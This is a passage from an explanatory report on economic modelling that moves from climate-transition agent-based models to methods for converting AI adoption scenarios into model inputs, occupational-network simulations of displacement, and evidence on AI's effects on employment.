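From each scenario they take the carbon price, the spread of electrification, the use of carbon capture and the trend in output per worker, which includes damage from gradual warming. They also split the energy industry into fossil electricity, renewable electricity and other energy. Firms pay the carbon price in proportion to their emissions and set their own prices at a fixed markup over cost. In simplified form,

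$$P_f=(1+\mu_s)(c_f+\tau e_f)$$

where $c_f$ is the firm's other cost per unit, $e_f$ its emissions per unit, $\tau$ the carbon price and $\mu_s$ the markup in its industry. With a markup of 20%, a carbon cost of €10 raises the price by €12.

Renewable producers have low running costs, and energy firms with relatively high profits invest more, so a higher carbon price helps renewables grow. This model therefore generates the move from fossil to renewable electricity, whereas the UK team imposed the whole transition.

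Under Net Zero, Italian GDP is about 1% lower in the short term and inflation is moderately higher. Long-run growth is stronger, mainly because of investment in renewable energy. The outcome also depends on how the government uses the carbon revenue. If it spends the money on public services, the short-term loss of GDP disappears. If it subsidises green energy, emissions fall faster at first, inflation rises less and long-run growth improves. Inflation rises in Italy but was neutral in the UK result, which is unsurprising because Italian firms in the model pay a carbon price and pass on their costs.

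Catalano and colleagues also find that the imposed carbon price may be too low to bring Italy's emissions to net zero. Parts of a scenario can thus be incompatible, and a model can reveal this only if it lets some of them respond to the others. The UK exercise could not have shown that firms would refuse to switch, because it imposed the switch on them.

Catalano and colleagues see their agreement with other models as a sign of reliability. An earlier study of Italy by Aiello and co-authors put the loss of GDP by 2050 at about 1% under Net Zero, 3% under Delayed Transition and up to 7% under Current Policies. But both studies used NGFS scenarios, so they could share errors, and the 1% losses in the two studies occur at different times. Catalano and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bachner and co-authors, in which the choice of model affected the size and even the sign of the results more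 than the assumptions about climate policy did.

### What an imposed path can show

A simulation with an imposed path gives a conditional projection, without a probability that the path will happen. An analyst who wanted the expected effect on GDP would have to calculate

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Y]=\sum_k p_k\,\Delta Y_k$$

where $\Delta Y_k$ is the effect of path $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The model supplies each $\Delta Y_k$, but the probabilities have to come from elsewhere, as they would for a path of AI adoption.

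Plausible paths to an agreed target can differ widely. The government and the CCC chose the same limit on emissions, yet the government's estimate of the net cost is six times as high. Officials relied less on changes in diet and flying, which left more emissions for expensive carbon removal, and they expected technology costs to fall more slowly. Recent government analysis had assumed that electric cars would never be cheaper to buy than petrol ones, while the CCC expected them to reach the same price within a few years. Evans reports that new electric cars were already cheaper on average by June 2026. The assessment also used outdated gas prices, taken from 2024 projections of 70p a therm by 2030, when gas was trading at 115p at the time of publication.

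Imposing the path also means that the economy can't affect the transition. In a recession, many families would postpone buying a heat pump, but the simulated families still buy theirs on schedule, which supports demand and makes the recession milder than it would be in reality.

### Letting technology costs respond

The third work package would restore some of these links. Youngman and colleagues plan to combine S-shaped adoption curves with Wright's law, under which the cost $c$ of a technology falls as its cumulative deployment $z$ grows:

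$$c(z)=c_0\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^{-b}$$

With $b=0.32$, each doubling of deployment cuts the cost by about 20%. Cheaper technology attracts more buyers, whose purchases reduce the cost again.

Historical data are better evidence that costs fall than that deployment causes the fall. The team's briefing reports that solar modules have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990 and wind turbines about 4%. But if deployment grows at a steady rate $g$, Wright's law gives $c=c_0e^{-bgt}$, the same exponential decline that would appear if costs fell over time regardless of deployment. A government could speed up the decline by deploying more only if deployment is the cause.

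Much of the path of a single country's technology costs would still depend on other countries. If the UK accounts for 1% of all the solar panels ever installed and doubles its total, the world total rises by 1%, and the cost falls by only 0.3%. The briefing reports that global trends determine solar costs in most countries, while local conditions matter more for wind. The team forecasts that in 2050 solar will cost $3 to $15 per megawatt-hour and wind will cost $43, approaching a floor of about $35.

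British choices would matter more for heat pumps and electric cars, because the team also plans to let simulated households decide when to buy them. It would link these households by location and social ties, so a family would be more likely to buy a heat pump if its neighbours had one. The strength of that influence would be another free parameter. Researchers have found that solar panels cluster locally in Fresno, California, but neighbours may also buy the same things because they have similar roofs and incomes.

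The Agile Initiative's account of the finished project mentions no results from this package. The researchers are looking for funding to continue for another year.

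## Writing an AI adoption path that the model can use

The UK team took its transition path from the Climate Change Committee. No official body publishes an equivalent for AI, and no law sets a level of AI use for 2040 to work backwards from. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path for the United States up to 2030, and attaches no probability to any of them. Readers can try their own assumptions in an online version, Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Anthropic's institute published the paper, and one of the starting values comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

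### Tasks, instances and two groups of workers

A task-based model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital, so automation moves tasks from one to the other. Korinek and colleagues divide each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and one review is an instance, so AI can do some reviews while people do the rest. Total output is

$$Y_t=\Big(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\, y_{i,t}^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\Big)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

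where $y_{i,t}$ is the output of instance $i$, $\omega_i$ is its share of spending before AI, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one instance can replace another. They set $\sigma$ to 0.5. If an instance becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, buyers want only about 5% more of it.

Five quantities define an AI path:

- $m_t$, the share of all labour tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay;
- $d_t$, diffusion, the share of those tasks' instances that firms actually do with AI;
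- $a_t$, the gain per instance, measured as a fall in the logarithm of its cost, so that a gain of 0.45 cuts the cost to $e^{-0.45}$, or 64%, of its earlier level;
- $\psi$, the share of AI use that automates the work, while in the remainder AI helps a worker do it;
- $\rho$, the number of new tasks for people that appear for each automated task.

The product $m_t d_t$ is the share of the economy's labour task instances that AI does. Multiplying it by the gain and by labour's 60% share of income gives the approximate rise in productivity. In the substantial scenario, the rise is $0.6\times0.30\times0.40\times0.45=0.032$, or about 3%.

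The automation share does not enter that calculation, but it strongly affects who receives the gain. When AI automates an instance, the whole payment for it moves from workers to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small.

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of US workers, and AI directly affects only these occupations. Employers that need fewer cognitive workers first stop replacing those who leave, then lay off any they still don't need.

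Two frictions slow the move into other work. The first is a search discount $\mu$, which makes an unemployed person looking outside their old group count as only a fraction of a normal job seeker. In US data, this fraction is 0.17 in normal times, when about one in seven people who find a job change group. The second is the posting speed $\theta_H$, the fraction of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month.

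### The three scenarios

The table gives the inputs, along with the median answers from a survey described below.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gain per instance (log) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
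| Automation share | – | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| New tasks per automated task | – | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Not asked |
| Search discount | – | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| Posting speed per month | – | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Not asked |

The starting value for tasks affected comes from data on Claude usage. The starting value for diffusion is based on a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues set it lower, at 10%, because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. The 2030 values are assumptions. Oddly, growing occupations advertise jobs fastest in the extreme scenario, which keeps unemployment in that scenario lower than it would otherwise be.

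Tasks affected and diffusion both follow S-shaped curves, so their product rises slowly at first. On the substantial path, AI does 1.4% of all task instances in mid-2026, about 4% at the start of 2028 and 12% at the start of 2030. Roughly three quarters of the increase comes in the last two years.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
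| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
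| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while the income of capital owners is 81% higher.

These results depend heavily on how fast wages adjust, and just as much on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half of the gap to their market-clearing level each year. If wages adjusted immediately, the extreme scenario would cut cognitive wages by 42% and leave only 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9% below its no-AI level to 30% above it, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

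An agent-based modeller should therefore use the adoption path from this work, but not its results for GDP, wages and unemployment. Those results come from an equilibrium model of how people respond, and the agent-based model should simulate that response itself.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then turned each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them. For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%.

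Respondents differed widely around the median. The middle half implied a GDP gain of between 3% and 19%, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it. The answers also depended on the question. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but the same group gave a median of 27% when asked about their own working hours.

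### Missing demand and missing differences

Korinek and colleagues list what their model omits. In the model, spending never falls short, so layoffs cannot reduce sales and cause more layoffs. It has no business cycles or financial crises. Workers differ only in their group and in whether they have a job. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, and a laid-off manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. All firms are equally able to adopt AI, and every region has the same mix of industries. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

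An agent-based model could also account for weak demand and differences between workers, because it tracks each household's income and spending. The size of the demand effect would still depend on the model's rules. In the Oxford model, for example, firms pay no dividends, which exaggerates the fall in spending.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published scenarios that include weak demand but give no numbers for it. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop where about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed two five-year scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s. Regulation, skill shortages and public resistance slow adoption in the baseline, while adoption is fast and broad in "runaway diffusion".

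| | Korinek and colleagues | Barhoumi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between scenarios | Capability, diffusion and disruption to workers | Speed of diffusion |
| Work affected | Cognitive | Cognitive and manual |
| Weak household demand | Left out | Included |
| Bank losses from defaults | Left out | Included |
| Output | Numbers for 2030 | Descriptions |

The workshop participants expected displaced workers to spend less while firms invested and produced more, but could not say whether prices would rise or fall. In the runaway scenario, they expected job losses to raise defaults on consumer loans. An agent-based modeller could impose a path from Korinek and colleagues and check whether these effects appear and how large they are. The published Oxford model could not show whether prices would rise or fall, because its price level does not respond to AI.

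### Converting the path into model inputs

The modeller begins with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could affect. Published scores are better at ranking occupations than at measuring how much of their work AI will do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scored occupations by matching 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to 332 work activities. It counted an activity only if it made up at least 0.05% of usage. Changing that threshold changed the scores a great deal but hardly altered the ranking of occupations.

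One solution is to take the ranking from the scores and the overall level from the path. If $e_o$ is the score of occupation $o$ and $n_o$ its share of total pay, the share of its work that AI does is

$$x_o(t)=d_t\,\min\Big(1,\ e_o\,\frac{m_t}{\sum_k n_k e_k}\Big)$$

On the substantial path, the share of tasks affected rises from 0.14 to 0.30, so every occupation's score more than doubles. An occupation that starts at 0.5 would exceed 100% of its tasks, so the modeller would have to cap its score at 1 and spread the excess over other occupations.

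Next, the modeller averages over the occupations in each industry $s$, using labour force surveys that record both:

$$x_s(t)=\sum_o w_{os}\,x_o(t)$$

where $w_{os}$ is the share of the industry's pay that goes to occupation $o$. Pay is the right weight for costs, but it can mislead about jobs. If AI takes over 6% of an industry's wage bill and most of that is well-paid work, fewer than 6% of its jobs are at stake.

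The third step turns AI use into labour needed per unit of output, relative to the level without AI:

$$\lambda_s=1-x_s\big[(1-\rho)\psi+(1-\psi)(1-e^{-a})\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the work that AI automates, minus new tasks. The second is the time AI saves the people it assists. In the Oxford model, the modeller would divide each firm's output per worker by $\lambda_s$ every quarter. This is the fixed-proportions version of a formula in Korinek and colleagues' solution. In their model, firms use more of an instance when it gets cheaper, so a gain of 0.45 frees 20% of the labour in assisted work, compared with 36% under fixed proportions.

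Consider an industry with one million workers, where cognitive work makes up 60% of labour, AI does 20% of that work, and half of the use is automation. Leaving aside assisted work and new tasks, labour per unit of output falls by

$$0.60\times0.20\times0.50=0.06$$

or 6%, which is 60,000 jobs if output stays the same. To keep all of them, output would have to grow by $1/0.94-1$, or 6.4%. Adding assisted work with a gain of 0.45 raises the loss to about 82,000 jobs, and one new task for every four automated would bring it back to about 67,000.

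A fall in the number of jobs does not have to mean dismissals. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Firms in the Oxford model would instead dismiss every surplus worker in the same quarter.

### Paying for the AI

The fourth step records what firms pay for AI. Suppose the industry sells £100 billion of output a year and spends £50,000 a year on each worker, so the 60,000 jobs cost £3 billion. With a gain of 0.45, AI does the same work for 64% of that, or £1.9 billion. The modeller therefore raises the industry's technical coefficient for information services by 1.9p per £1 of output.

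The saving is £1.1 billion, or 1.1% of sales. Even if firms passed all of it on to customers, the percentage rise in sales volume would have to be almost six times the percentage fall in price to keep the 60,000 jobs. Few products have demand that responsive, so rising incomes elsewhere or new tasks would have to account for most of any jobs kept.

The modeller also has to decide who receives the £1.9 billion. If British firms buy four fifths of their AI services from American companies, about £1.5 billion leaves the country and £0.4 billion becomes income for domestic suppliers. A country that hosts the suppliers would keep much more of the spending, so the same adoption path can have quite different effects on demand in the US and the UK.

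The fifth input is investment in data centres. Korinek and colleagues do not separate computing equipment from other capital, but their results show how much capital the scenarios require overall. In their model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. By 2030 it is 13.8% larger than without AI in the substantial scenario, an increase worth about half a year's GDP, and 56.3% larger in the extreme scenario, an increase worth nearly two years' GDP. If firms build this extra capital between mid-2026 and 2030, the additional investment averages about 14% of GDP a year in the substantial scenario and more than half of GDP a year in the extreme one.

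Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. Their reason is that data centres draw on a world market for finance and take only a year or two to build. In an agent-based model, the modeller would have to specify who lends the money, because the accounting requires it. If no plausible set of lenders could supply enough, the modeller would have to assume slower adoption or much cheaper computing.

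Data centres are easy to count twice. The price of an AI service already covers the cost of the data centre behind it, so the model should not also include the building as a cost to the firms that buy the service. The data centre is the supplier's investment, and if the supplier builds it in Texas, it does not add to investment in Britain.

### How uncertain each input is

Estimates of which tasks AI affects depend on the method. Theoretical exposure measures the tasks a language model could do, observed exposure counts the tasks people already use it for, and reported exposure is based on workers' own answers. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked Claude usage to a survey of about 9,700 users and found that reported exposure was higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. The sample overrepresented computing and mathematics workers, who made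 up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US workers.

AI capability is also changing faster than these measures capture. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The usage data behind the starting value of 0.14 date from late 2025, before most of this rise. Freelance projects come with a clear brief and need little knowledge of a particular workplace, so the score cannot simply replace $m_t$. But the modest scenario assumes AI will be able to do only about a third of cognitive work by 2030, which now looks low.

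In the million-worker industry, the public's two answers about capability give very different results. If AI can do 71% of cognitive work, firms use it for 40% of that work, and half of that use is automation, the industry needs 85,000 fewer workers. If we instead use the 27% that people gave for their own hours, it needs 32,000 fewer.

The automation share varies by product. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about 50% on its chat website. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, the share was 45% in a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025. Raising the automation share from 50% to 77% in the example increases job losses from 60,000 to 92,000.

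Even a perfect measure of automated conversations would not give $\psi$. Anthropic classifies a request such as "translate this document" as automated because the user leaves the work to Claude. Usage records look the same whether the user is a translator who then checks the text and takes on more clients or a company that no longer hires translators.

Trials give a range for the productivity gain per task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, and most used older AI models.

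A larger difficulty is deciding where in the production process to measure the gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools, including agents that work on their own, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not increase.

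Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that still needs people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort of 0.25, half the value that Korinek and colleagues use across tasks. Consistent with this explanation, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

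In the simulated software industry, labour per unit of output would fall by 64% if the analyst measured output in code changes, but by 23% if the measure were releases. Releases are the better choice for an economic model because they are closer to what customers pay for. However, they are a poor guide to quality, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

New tasks are the hardest input to estimate. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that the creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the US from 1947 to 1987, then fell to about half the rate of automation over the next 30 years. Neither period included a technology that might also learn the new tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations.

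Because the inputs are multiplied together, their uncertainties compound. With assisted work left out, the million-worker industry would need about 10,000 fewer workers on the modest path, 65,000 fewer on the substantial path and 260,000 fewer on the extreme one. The inputs are also likely to move together, since a more capable AI can do more tasks, save more time on each and work with less help. Varying one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values would therefore understate the range of outcomes.

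## Projecting who loses work and where they go

An adoption path determines how many workers an industry no longer needs, such as the 60,000 in the earlier example, but not where they go. That depends on which other jobs they can do, and a model with 18 industries has almost no information about this. The Oxford model fills every vacancy from one random queue, regardless of which jobs people can do. Confining people to their own industry would be no better, because an accountant who lost a job at a hotel chain could then become a chef but not an accountant at a hospital.

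Some economists therefore classify workers by occupation and use survey data on which occupations people actually move between.

### A network of occupations

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, simulated US workers moving through a network of 464 occupations. The links come from job changes that people reported in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, between 2010 and 2017. The link from occupation $i$ to occupation $j$ has the strength

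$$A_{ij}=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } i=j\\ (1-r)\,P_{ij} & \text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the probability that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of people leaving occupation $i$ who move to $j$.

The agents are workers, with or without a job. The model has no firms, only a number of vacancies $v_i$ in each occupation. The modeller sets a target number of jobs $d_i^{\dagger}$ for each occupation and can change it over time, which is how automation enters. The current number of jobs, $d_i$, is the number of employed people $e_i$ plus vacancies. Each time step covers about seven weeks:

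1. In every occupation, a fraction $\delta_u$ of workers lose their jobs at random. Where there are more jobs than the target, employed workers face an additional risk of dismissal of $\gamma\,(d_i-d_i^{\dagger})/e_i$, where $\gamma$ is the speed of adjustment.
2. Vacancies open at a basic rate $\delta_v$, and faster where there are fewer jobs than the target. They accept applications from the next step.
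3. Each unemployed person applies for one job. The probability that someone from occupation $i$ applies to occupation $j$ is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}}$$

4. Employers choose one applicant at random for each vacancy. Vacancies without applicants stay open.

Suppose accountants can stay in accountancy, move into management or become clerks, with link strengths of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If there are 100 vacancies in accountancy, 60 in management and 40 for clerks, about 70% of unemployed accountants apply for accountancy jobs and 23% for management jobs. If AI cuts accountancy vacancies to 20, only 31% apply for accountancy jobs and 51% for management jobs. Unemployed managers then face more competition from accountants, even though AI has not reduced the number of management jobs.

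The model's equations for average flows show how much competition matters. If an occupation has $v_j$ vacancies and receives $s_j$ applications, each application succeeds with probability

$$\frac{v_j}{s_j}\left(1-e^{-s_j/v_j}\right)$$

With one application per vacancy, this is 63%, because some vacancies attract several people and others nobody. With three per vacancy it is 32%.

### The automation shock of 2021

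The 2021 simulations used estimates from before the current generation of AI. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had asked experts which of 70 occupations computers could take over, then used machine learning to extend the answers to 702 occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treated the resulting probabilities as shares of jobs lost, so an occupation with a probability of 0.72 lost 72% of its jobs. They acknowledged that this was a simplification, since a job that a computer could do may survive for reasons of cost or law. In the simulations, most of the change happened within about ten years.

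They also kept the total number of jobs constant by assuming everyone else would work shorter hours. There were therefore always enough jobs for everyone, and any extra unemployment came from people and vacancies failing to match. To measure how much the network contributed, they repeated the simulation with a network in which every move was equally easy.

| Rate | Observed network | All moves equally easy |
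|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | about 1.0% |

Restricted mobility more than doubled the rise in unemployment and accounted for practically all of the rise in long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks).

Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same automation probability, about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 21% among dispatchers and fell by 17% among pharmacy aides, who could easily move into occupations with growing demand. Electricians and childcare workers had probabilities below 0.2, so an exposure score alone would have ranked them at lower risk than pharmacy aides. Their long-term unemployment rose, however, because displaced workers from other occupations applied for the same jobs.

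The results also depended on how unevenly the shock was spread across occupations. When the modellers used a different set of estimates, in which machine learning affected most occupations to a similar degree, total unemployment hardly changed. AI could therefore cause more unemployment if the work it does is concentrated in a few occupations than if the same amount is spread across all of them.

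The 2021 ranking of which workers lose most is out of date. Frey and Osborne's estimates put low-wage occupations at most risk, and low-wage workers also tended to have the worst positions in the network. In their 2025 review of the evidence on AI, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that exposure is highest in well-paid occupations. The network mechanism still applies, and they note that an occupation next to heavily affected ones may be more exposed than its own tasks alone would make it.

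### Estimating the network model with neural networks

The 2021 modellers calibrated their model to the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to fall when vacancies rise, during the US business cycle from 2008 to 2018. In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) instead tested neural posterior estimation, which Wiese and colleagues had used for the Oxford model. They used it to estimate the rate of job loss $\delta_u$, the rate at which vacancies open $\delta_v$, and the probability $r$ of staying in the same occupation.

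The study simulated about 78 years of the US labour market, with an automation shock to all 464 occupations after 30 years. There was no real time series to match, so it ran the model with the 2021 parameter values, treated the output as the observed data, and checked whether the method could recover those values. The method recovered them, and the three estimates were only weakly correlated (between −0.21 and 0.24), so it could largely tell the parameters apart. But this shows only that the method works when the model is exactly right. Real job changes do not follow the model's rules, and no record contains 48 years of adjustment to AI.

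The precision of the estimates depended on how the researchers summarised the output. In a test with ten invented occupations, standard statistics such as averages and quartiles gave broad estimates. A second neural network that learned its own summaries gave much narrower ones, but it did worse on a check of the stated uncertainty. Over many trials, the true value should fall equally often in every part of the estimated distribution. With the learned summaries it fell too often in the middle, so the stated uncertainty is unreliable. This pattern normally means that the estimated range is too wide, although Lopes Alves and colleagues take it as a sign of overconfidence.

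They then drew 100 parameter sets from the most probable region, fixed $r$ at 0.55, and ran the model with each. The results fell into three patterns. With low rates of job loss and job creation, the labour market was fairly stable. With high rates, many jobs appeared and disappeared at once, and unemployment tended to be higher. The remaining runs fell in between. Running only the best estimate would miss this variation, so a projection for AI should report results for many plausible parameter sets.

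Individual job histories might narrow the range for these three parameters, but the researchers ran out of computer memory when they tried to use them, because storing 1,000 simulations would have taken about 243 gigabytes. Estimating the parameters would still not show how much AI reduces demand in each occupation, because the model takes that path as an assumption.

### Wage losses when similar jobs disappear together

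In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) uses an equilibrium model in which the labor market adjusts mainly through wages, which the network model leaves out. Workers choose the occupation that pays them best, given how productive they would be in each. Fan places 306 US occupations in a three-dimensional space of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, and assumes that people who are good at one occupation tend to be good at others nearby.

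The key number is the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which relative employment in two occupations changes when their relative wage changes by 1%. For moves between different types of skill, Fan estimates an elasticity $\theta$ of 1.10. Within one type of skill it is

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely productivity in similar occupations is correlated. For cognitive work, $\rho$ is 0.77 and the elasticity 4.8. For manual work, the values are 0.48 and 2.1. A conventional model with one elasticity for all moves gives 3.12, which greatly overstates how easily a clerk becomes a carpenter.

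These estimates partly support Korinek and colleagues' decision to treat cognitive workers as one group, since moves within cognitive work are more than four times as responsive as moves between skill types. But easy moves help little if the new occupation is also losing work. A data analyst could switch to market research or financial analysis, and AI affects both. Fan finds that automation and AI each concentrate in similar occupations in this way, with two results:

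- If demand for an occupation's labour falls by 10%, its wage falls by between 2% and 5%. The conventional model gives 3% for every occupation.
- By changing occupation, workers recover only about 20% of the wages they would otherwise have lost to automation, against 30% in the conventional model.

Both are long-run results. Fan also built a dynamic version to study the speed of change. Automation spread gradually from 1985, and workers changing occupation absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand, though wage gaps of up to 50% opened between highly exposed and less exposed occupations. In a hypothetical scenario, AI reaches the scale of that automation by 2030. Workers changing occupation absorb less than a third of the shift at first, and wages fall sharply. Workers recover about a third of their losses during the transition. Anticipating the change helps workers little, because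 the occupations they would retrain for face similar threats.

Fan estimated the elasticities from automation between 1980 and 2010, which mostly affected manual work, and used ChatGPT to judge which of 19,200 tasks AI could do. The size of the AI effect is therefore less certain than the general mechanism. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding that exposed workers lose income. In US administrative records, earnings were lower among workers exposed to labour-saving technology, in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs.

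Workers in Fan's model can lose pay but not their jobs, and the reverse is true in the network model. An assessment of AI needs to include both kinds of loss, since people who expect a long job search may accept lower pay.

### Employment since the arrival of generative AI

Past projections of job losses have a poor record. Anthropic (2026) cites a well-known study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. The US government's occupational forecasts have got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation. Anthropic's early data, published in March 2026, show limited evidence that AI has affected employment.

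Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have likewise found no clear difference in employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how large an effect these studies could have missed. US workers used generative AI in 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would be roughly 2% lower, or about three million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million.

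Meng and Chen re-estimated two earlier comparisons, one from the Budget Lab at Yale and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. They report how much the logarithm of employment falls per unit of work time done with AI.

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.9% to +7.9% | −4.8% to +6.5% |
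| Largest response compatible with the data | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Response if all saved time became job cuts | 0.36 | 0.35 |

On the Budget Lab figures, employment in an occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI would fall by 3.5% if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. The data rule out only falls of more than 3.8%, so the studies are compatible both with no effect and with employers cutting as many jobs as the time savings allow. A third comparison, across 686 occupations, also did not rule out employers turning all the saved time into job cuts. To do so with the same central estimate, its standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller.

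The calculation assumes that employment responds equally strongly to AI use in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results. The calculation also assumes that AI does not affect the comparison occupations, which the network model gives reason to doubt. If displaced accountants take office jobs that AI does not directly affect, employment in those jobs rises and the measured gap between the two groups overstates the loss. If they compete for those jobs but don't get them, they may prolong unemployment among people from the comparison occupations, and a study of unemployment rates would understate the damage.

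### Missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour research group, and the organisation RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs.

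The 1.5 million figure is sensitive to the trend it is measured against. A slowdown of about 0.7 percentage points a year in white-collar employment growth since the end of 2019, whatever its cause, would produce the whole gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around AI.

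Estimates also depend on how white-collar work is defined. A similar measure, described in Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), counts everyone who works in finance, information, and professional and business services, so it includes the cleaners at a bank and leaves out the accountants at a hospital. A model with 18 industries has the same problem. These sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month, but a count by industry cannot show whether this reversal affected the occupations that use AI.

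The report's figures on job advertisements are more relevant to the question. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy was almost unchanged. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

### Young workers

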